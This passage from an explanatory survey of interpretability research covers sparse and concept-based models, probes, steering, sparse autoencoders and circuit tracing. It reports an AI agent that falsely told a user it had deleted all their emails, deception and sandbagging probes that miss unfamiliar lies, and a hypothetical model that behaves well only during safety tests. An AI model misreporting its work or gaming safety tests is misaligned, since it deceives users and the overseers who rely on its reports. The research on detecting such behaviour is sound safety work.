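One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that detects an opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the model's choice. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Freezing everything else left the model's performance on the task intact, while removing the circuit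 made performance much worse.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply nested the list is by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, which is lower than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long nested lists would fool the model. Such lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation was correct, because they used it to predict a mistake nobody had been looking for.

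Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text, although making it larger can recover some of the lost ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day of work.

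They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A bridged model might eventually help researchers study a narrow but important subject such as deception.

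*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The models were still small, including OpenAI's coding model and one trained on simple stories.

### Language models built around named concepts

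In February 2026 a company called Guide Labs released a language model with eight billion parameters. The announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. (The link to training data shows which passages are similar to the output, not which ones caused it.)

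Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how it works. Software labeled the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts, and training pushed the model to predict which ones appear in each passage. Just before the output, the model splits its final vector into three parts, so that the score for any token is a sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

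Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 5, with 2 from the concept "football", 1 from other named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. Deleting "football" at this step would lower the score by exactly 2. This breakdown doesn't need a second model to estimate the reasons for the score, so it answers Rudin's main objection for this one step.

Julius Adebayo, who led the saliency tests, co-wrote the Steerling paper. Steerling's design also improves on integrated gradients, which needs a blank input to start from. Most networks have never learned to represent a blank input, but Steerling learns by filling in hidden words, so it already has a representation of a missing word.

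Building concepts into a model also adds much less overhead than sparsity does. The concept parts make up about 4% of Steerling's parameters, though the share is far larger in small models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes a Steerling-style model with 623 concepts and 6.07 million parameters, compared with 4.21 million for the ordinary version. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept parts across a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and some of that gap may come from Steerling's shorter training.

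It is less clear how much of the model people can understand. Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each score that comes from concepts, but they include concepts without names, so a high share doesn't mean that people can understand most of the reasons for a score. The names are also imperfect. When annotators saw only the words most associated with a concept, they found a recognizable idea 55% of the time and called the words incoherent or noisy 17% of the time. A concept can also carry hidden information, as when "sports" includes information about gender.

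Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the entire model is understandable. As with the bird classifier, ordinary layers do most of the computation before the readable step. If a model like this behaved well only during safety tests, a concept such as "evaluation" might appear among the reasons for a refusal. But we couldn't tell from the sum how the earlier layers had detected the test, and the information that determined the refusal could be in an unnamed concept.

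## Finding concepts inside a trained network

Many of Steerling's concepts have names because Guide Labs built them in. Most models have no such labels, so researchers have to look for concepts in the activations that training produced. If they know which concept they want, such as deception, they can collect examples of it and look for a matching pattern, but finding concepts that nobody thought to look for is harder.

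### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property they have chosen. A linear probe calculates

score = w·h + b

where h is the vector of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its matching weight and adds the results. A score above zero means that the probe has detected the property.

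One way to choose w is to take the average activations for examples with the property and subtract the average for examples without it, which gives the difference-of-means direction. Suppose a toy model has two activations and we want to detect harmful requests. Two harmful requests give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3), so w = (3, −1). At the point halfway between the averages, (3.5, 2.5), w·h is 8, so we set b to −8 to put the boundary there. The probe labels a new request with activations (5, 5) harmful because it scores 15 − 5 − 8 = 2, and one with activations (3, 3) harmless because it scores 9 − 3 − 8 = −2.

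Many probes use logistic regression instead. It turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−score), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels for the training examples as probable as possible. A score of 2 means an 88% chance that the request is harmful, and −2 means 12%.

Linear probes need little enough compute to run on everything a model processes or generates. But they will use any pattern that separates the training examples, even one unrelated to the property they are meant to detect, so researchers also test them on different kinds of examples.

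### Detecting unfamiliar lies

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, ran this test on a deception probe for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They gave the model about 200 true and false statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. The model processed each statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be honest and once after being told to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of every statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

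They then tested the probe on ten sets of answers the model had written itself, covering many kinds of lie. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The probe's average score was 0.689. It scored a nearly perfect 0.984 on a game in which the prompt included an explicit instruction to lie, but only 0.374 on answers the model gave under pressure to lie about facts. The second score is worse than guessing, because the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

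The activations did contain the information the probe needed. Natarajan and colleagues trained new probes, each on examples from the same set it was tested on, and these scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The original probe had found a direction that separated its own training examples but often failed on other sets.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. A probe trained on role-played deception scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about concealed insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

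Yoo and Skapars closed most of the gap by restricting the role-play probe to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions out of 100. However, they chose these directions using labeled examples from the sets they were testing on, and a developer facing an unknown kind of lie wouldn't have such examples. They also tried a more realistic method, in which a language model described each direction and judged whether it captured something general about deception. This raised the lower insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662.

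Unfamiliar lies matter most for existential safety, because developers can't collect labeled examples of how a more capable future system will deceive people. Natarajan and colleagues recommend training a separate probe for each specific threat. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71% of the differences in performance. Choosing the best wording for each set after seeing the results raised the average score from 0.689 to 0.797, but the best single probe chosen in advance averaged only 0.721. A developer who follows their advice also has to guess correctly how the model will deceive.

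A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still be hard to use. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps and sometimes misreport what they did. One agent ran out of its query quota, deleted no emails, and told the user that it had deleted all of them. A probe for such false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. When its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of innocent turns (steps in the agent's work), it caught 7 of 37 dishonest runs. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37.

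Even a 2% false-alarm rate per turn adds up when an agent takes many turns. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so if the errors were independent, about 28% of honest runs of that length would set off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The agents that made the false claims were Gemini models, but Zhang and colleagues fed their transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model instead. The probe therefore detects how another model represents a transcript, which is useful for monitoring but doesn't show what happened inside Gemini.

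### Steering

Even a probe that works on every test set shows only that the network's activations correlate with a concept. A model might represent whether a user means harm without using that information to decide whether to refuse, just as the safe program on the lava grid might detect guardrails without acting on them. In that case, changing the representation would not change whether the model refuses.

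To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change it and see what happens. This is called steering. While the model is running, they add the direction to its activations:

h_new = h + αw

The number α sets the strength of the push. In the toy example, setting α = 1 changes the harmless request's activations from (3, 3) to (6, 2) and raises its score from −2 to 8. The later layers then run on the changed activations. If the model now refuses the harmless request, the direction affects refusals.

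Researchers can also remove the direction:

h_new = h − (w·h / w·w) w

For the harmful request with activations (5, 5), both w·h and w·w equal 10, so this subtracts w once and leaves (2, 6). Now w·h is 0, so the activations have no component along w. If the model stops refusing harmful requests, it was relying on the removed component to refuse them.

Yoo and Skapars cite a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues that found a single direction that controls refusal in this way. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, uses the same result to show how to test a claim about a model's internals. If one direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model answer requests it normally refuses. Steering vectors can be very simple to make. Anthropic built one from a single pair of contrasting prompts for an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more elaborate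 methods did no better.

Steering can still mislead, because a strong push may take the activations far outside their normal range and change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept. Google DeepMind considers ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One check is to push equally hard in random directions and see whether the behaviour changes as much. The opposite mistake is also possible. Networks show self-repair, in which other components make up for a missing one, so a researcher can remove something important and see little change.

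### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Probes and steering vectors both start from a concept that a person has thought of. To find concepts that nobody has thought of, researchers can start with individual neurons and check what each one responds to. In early studies, this often gave confusing results. The most famous example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

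The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Take a network with two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| The text is in French | (1, 0) |
| The text is about law | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| The text is sarcastic | (−0.5, −0.87) |

A text that is only French gives activations of (1, 0). Measuring the three features gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so if the network treats negative values as zero, it detects only French. A sarcastic French text about law gives the sum of all three directions, which is (0, 0), so the network detects none of the features. The scheme therefore works only when few features are present at once, as is usual in real text. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the first responds to all three features and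 the second to two.

Real networks have thousands of dimensions, enough for a huge number of directions to be almost at right angles and so barely interfere with each other. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, compares this to compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from surprisingly few measurements. If few features are active, one can work out which ones produced a given set of activations.

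However, a neuron may respond to several unrelated features for reasons other than superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three. The simplest is that a network has enough room for its features but stores them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For instance, two neurons can hold two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) without interference, yet each neuron responds to both.

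### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations h at one layer.
2. An encoder converts each h into a strength f for every feature in the dictionary, setting negative strengths to zero: f = max(0, Eh + c), where E is a table of weights and c a list of constants. The dictionary is much larger than the number of activations. Google DeepMind has used dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B.
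3. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d and adds up the results to make a copy of the activations: ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … (plus a constant).
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activations and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

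Suppose h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can copy h perfectly by using the first two with strengths 3 and 4, or the third alone with strength 5. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Some versions penalize the number of active features instead, or allow only a fixed number.

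Researchers don't specify what the autoencoder's features should mean. After training, a language model usually reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. To check the description, researchers give it to a model along with new passages and have the model predict how strongly the feature will activate on each.

### Autoencoders against simpler methods

Researchers have no list of a model's true features to compare with the dictionary, so it is hard to know how good an autoencoder is. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders helped with a practical task, and published disappointing results in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests, including kinds that weren't in the detector's training data. The researchers had expected autoencoders to do well, because a detector built from a few meaningful features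 seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

They trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 requests, some of them disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test requests looked harmful but were not, such as one that asked the model to repeat a dangerous text in capital letters.

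An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature could properly separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did very well on requests like those in the training data but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

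Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's copy of the activations. The AUROC of these probes was 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had evidently discarded relevant information. The team couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the right features or whether "harmful intent" is not made of a few basic concepts.

The linear probe did far better here than the deception probes on unfamiliar lies. One likely reason is that a harmful request usually shows its purpose in the text, while the same sentence can be honest or deceptive depending on what the model knows. The probe's training data also included several jailbreaks, so it had been trained on some disguised requests.

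The probe had also benefited from the autoencoders. In an early version of the data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before training the final probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect punctuation. But other methods might have found the mistake too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple alternatives when they looked for misleading patterns and poor-quality data.

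Google DeepMind's team gave research on autoencoders a lower priority after this, but kept using them as a tool. By the end of 2025, it considered them powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. For example, autoencoders had revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead of using an autoencoder.

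This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on the features being real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this, much as earlier checks had tested saliency maps. It compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some parts kept random values instead of being trained. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, and worked about as well for detecting concepts and editing the model's behaviour. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. These results mean that the usual scores can't be used to distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one, though they don't prove that features in real models are meaningless.

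Another test is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's copy and run the remaining layers on it. If the copy preserved everything the model uses, the model would predict as well as before. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, with the copy in place, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

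Critics of autoencoders find this comparison more revealing than a raw error score because each further improvement in prediction takes more computing power than the last. A small increase in error can therefore undo the gains from most of a model's training. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power can still do a great deal, which suggests that the dictionary captures most of what is common and simple. But it may miss whatever made GPT-4 better than weaker models, which is probably what a safety researcher would most want to examine. Following a computation through several layers makes the problem worse, since each layer needs its own autoencoder and the errors can add up.

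Autoencoders also produce too much output to read. An ordinary one lists the active features for every token, so if 50 are active at a time, a reply of 1,000 tokens produces 50,000 entries, many of them about grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described a simple remedy by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program. Their turn-averaged autoencoder averages the activations over everything one speaker says in a turn and looks for features in the average, so the same reply would have only 50 entries.

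In one example, a chatbot wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The strongest features from an ordinary autoencoder were about arithmetic and digits. The strongest feature from the turn-averaged autoencoder was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

The researchers trained both kinds on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them. Claude preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often include specific words from the text. The averaged features are therefore better for the gist of a long conversation and worse for details. Anthropic calls these results preliminary.

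### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers built autoencoders because they thought individual neurons were too confusing to study. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped find some of the best-known examples of confusing neurons.

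Cammarata went back to InceptionV1 and concluded that the network did not need to store unrelated things in the same neuron. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have. In another famous case, a car feature seemed to be spread across a group of dog neurons, as superposition would predict. But this would store the car only if later neurons recovered it from the dog neurons, and he found none that did.

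The last layer of InceptionV1 really was hard to interpret, which he attributes to the network's design. When he trained a network of the same size on the same data but with a more modern architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then varied the network's size 300-fold and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the main cause of confusing neurons, the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated things.

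Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main function. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole.) Another 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%.

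Cammarata thinks many neurons that still look confusing developed from a single idea. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then learned "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the 90% figure hard to interpret, because people with enough imagination can find a connection between almost any two things. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on where one draws the line and that his audits were preliminary.

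Some researchers were enthusiastic about the essay and others were sceptical, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda thought the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

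Arora, Wu and colleagues had defended neurons before him. In January 2026 they found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. In November Goodfire added its own measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which studied the feed-forward neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

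They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a random passage is unlikely to mention, for example, the *Titanic*. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. They could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These tests answer part of Potts's complaint by showing that the descriptions can be used to predict how neurons behave. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

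One reply was that the results depend on the texts Goodfire chose. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, pointed out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, and suggested repeating the tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. As with deception probes, the concern is that a description could fit a neuron perfectly on ordinary web pages and be wrong in the rare situation where the model does something dangerous.

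The choice of model may matter too. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, although Cammarata saw little difference. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) offers a possible reason. In two mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens it sent to each expert. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire used.

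Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, took a different approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the model more likely to output "John", which is correct in both cases because the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

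*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. It reports that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Autoencoder features had performed similarly. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also need no second network, so researchers who use them don't have to worry about what an autoencoder's copy left out.

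The number of neurons involved remains a problem. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's test. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear and accurate label, a researcher would still have to work out what they do together.

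## Tracing how a network computes an answer

A list of labeled neurons or features describes what a network represents, but not how it uses that information to reach an answer. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, but they advise care about what to conclude from its presence. To find out how a network uses information, researchers look for circuits, like the one that matches quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model.

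### Activation patching

The basic method is activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. For example, the right way to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is "Austin". If we replace Dallas with Oakland, it is "Sacramento". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Oakland prompt and record its scores for the two answers.
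3. Run the Oakland prompt again, but overwrite one internal value with the saved value from the Dallas run. This could be the residual stream at the city's position after layer 10.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally and measure how far the answer has moved towards Austin.

Let d be the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". The effect of the patch is

effect = (d_patched − d_Oakland) / (d_Dallas − d_Oakland)

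Suppose d is 4 on the Dallas prompt, −4 on the Oakland prompt and 2 after the patch. The effect is 6/8, so copying this one value moved d 75% of the way from its Oakland value to its Dallas value.

Researchers repeat this at every layer and position to see where the information travels. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the city's position, so a patch there changes the answer completely and a patch at the last word does nothing. By the final layer, attention has carried the information forward to the last word, so only a patch there changes the answer. Patching single attention heads or neurons in the layers between can identify which ones carried or transformed the information.

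Patching is less likely than steering to push activations far outside their normal range, because the copied value is one the model produced on a real prompt. However, a mixture of two runs can still be unusual.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues as the standard for tracing a circuit by hand. They examined how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Using path patching, which copies a value only along the route from one component to another, they found 26 attention heads that perform this task together. Some detect that John appears twice, others turn attention away from him, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

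Each patch requires its own run, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at every position in the text. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with gradients:

estimated change in d = (activation on Dallas − activation on Oakland) × gradient of d

If a neuron's activation is 3 on the Dallas prompt and 1 on the Oakland prompt, and d rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the estimate is 1. Software can calculate the gradients for all the neurons in one backward pass. The estimate can be wrong for the same reason a simple saliency map can. Careful researchers use it to choose candidate neurons and then test them by changing their activations.

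### How to build an attribution graph

Activation patching works best when someone already has a guess about what to vary. An attribution graph starts from a single prompt and tries to show all the important steps at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), a team at Anthropic, describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. **Build a readable substitute.** The team trains a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward parts. A sparse autoencoder copies activations at one point, but a transcoder predicts what a feed-forward part will output from what goes into it. It does this with a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.
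2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The substitute is imperfect, so the team adds "error nodes" that contain whatever it got wrong. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
3. **Trace the connections.** A feature's contribution to a later feature is its own strength times the weight of the connection between them. If "Dallas" has a strength of 2 and its connection to "Texas" has a weight of 1.5, it adds 3 to the input of "Texas". The contributions to each feature add up to its total input.
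4. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes those with little influence on the answer, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. **Group and label.** Hundreds of nodes remain, so a researcher reads examples of text that activate them and groups those with similar roles.
6. **Intervene.** The researcher suppresses or activates a group of features in the original model and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

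The last step is essential, because two systems can give the same answer by different methods. Without the corrections, the substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. (The team had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered very confidently.)

### Case studies from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their substitute for the model had 30 million features.

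They began with the Dallas question, which the model might have answered from memory or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin", and "Dallas" was also connected directly to "Austin".

To check the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a question about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. This is strong evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

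More surprisingly, Haiku represented possible rhymes before it began a line of verse. It writes one token at a time, so it could in principle have looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and the "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like" in the middle of the second line.

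When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a line that led naturally to "habit" instead. They also inserted the features for a planned word ("rabbit" or "green") into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, possibly because Haiku does not always plan or because the substitute lacks the relevant features.

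Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes. One estimates the sum as near 92. The other uses features that work like a memorized addition table to determine that the sum ends in 5, since the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

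Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process. A model can therefore give a sincere-sounding but false account of its reasoning without lying, even on a trivial question.

The same addition features are also active in text that isn't an arithmetic problem, so testing them only on arithmetic problems would miss some of their uses. The feature for adding 6 and 9, for example, was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was about to write the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

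### What the graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The error nodes hide some of the computation. They have no incoming connections and no interpretation, so a path traced back to one stops there.

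The graphs also don't explain the model's attention patterns. The method copies these from the original model, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Lindsey and colleagues found an example of this when they asked Haiku for the opposite of "small". The features for "opposite" seemed to work mainly by changing which words the model's attention heads attended to, and the graph left out this step. The Transformer Circuits Thread lists a follow-up from July 2025 that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs.

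The substitute may also compute the answer differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder rewrote a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps. The sparsity penalty encouraged this because skipping the middle step can reduce the number of active features. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

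This casts some doubt on the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which might be a shortcut that exists only in the substitute. The evidence for the two-step route is better because the California experiment changed Haiku's own output. Lindsey and colleagues likewise treat effects on the model's output as their most important check. Some of the effects they measured on other features are bound to agree with the graph because of how the intervention works.

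Interpreting a graph also takes labour. A trained person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, and experiments take further time. This is quick for a research project but very slow for a company whose model answers millions of questions a day.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can avoid the substitute's errors by tracing the model's own neurons. In a January 2026 paper produced mostly at the research organization Transluce, Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that matched its subject, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent".

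They judged a circuit by freezing everything outside it at average values. If m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, then

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_nothing) / (m_model − m_nothing)

where m_nothing is the preference when every component is frozen. If the full model scores 5, the circuit alone scores 4.6 and the frozen model scores 1, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 90%. They also froze the circuit and left everything else running, in which case a complete circuit should leave no preference for the correct verb.

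About 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier work, partly because it measured the combined output of each feed-forward layer instead of the individual activations inside it. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Finding out how the neurons are connected is harder. When Arora and colleagues kept only the strongest connections, they needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

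They also traced the Dallas question and found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. Across 50 similar questions, turning down a single neuron for saying a capital switched most answers from the capital to the state. This makes Anthropic's explanation more credible, since they reached almost the same account with a different model and without a transcoder.

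Both teams chose a task and then looked for its circuit. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), mostly at Goodfire, worked in the opposite direction in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts, recorded which neurons mattered most to each prediction, and searched for groups of neurons that kept appearing together. They found thousands of groups and tested them on new prompts.

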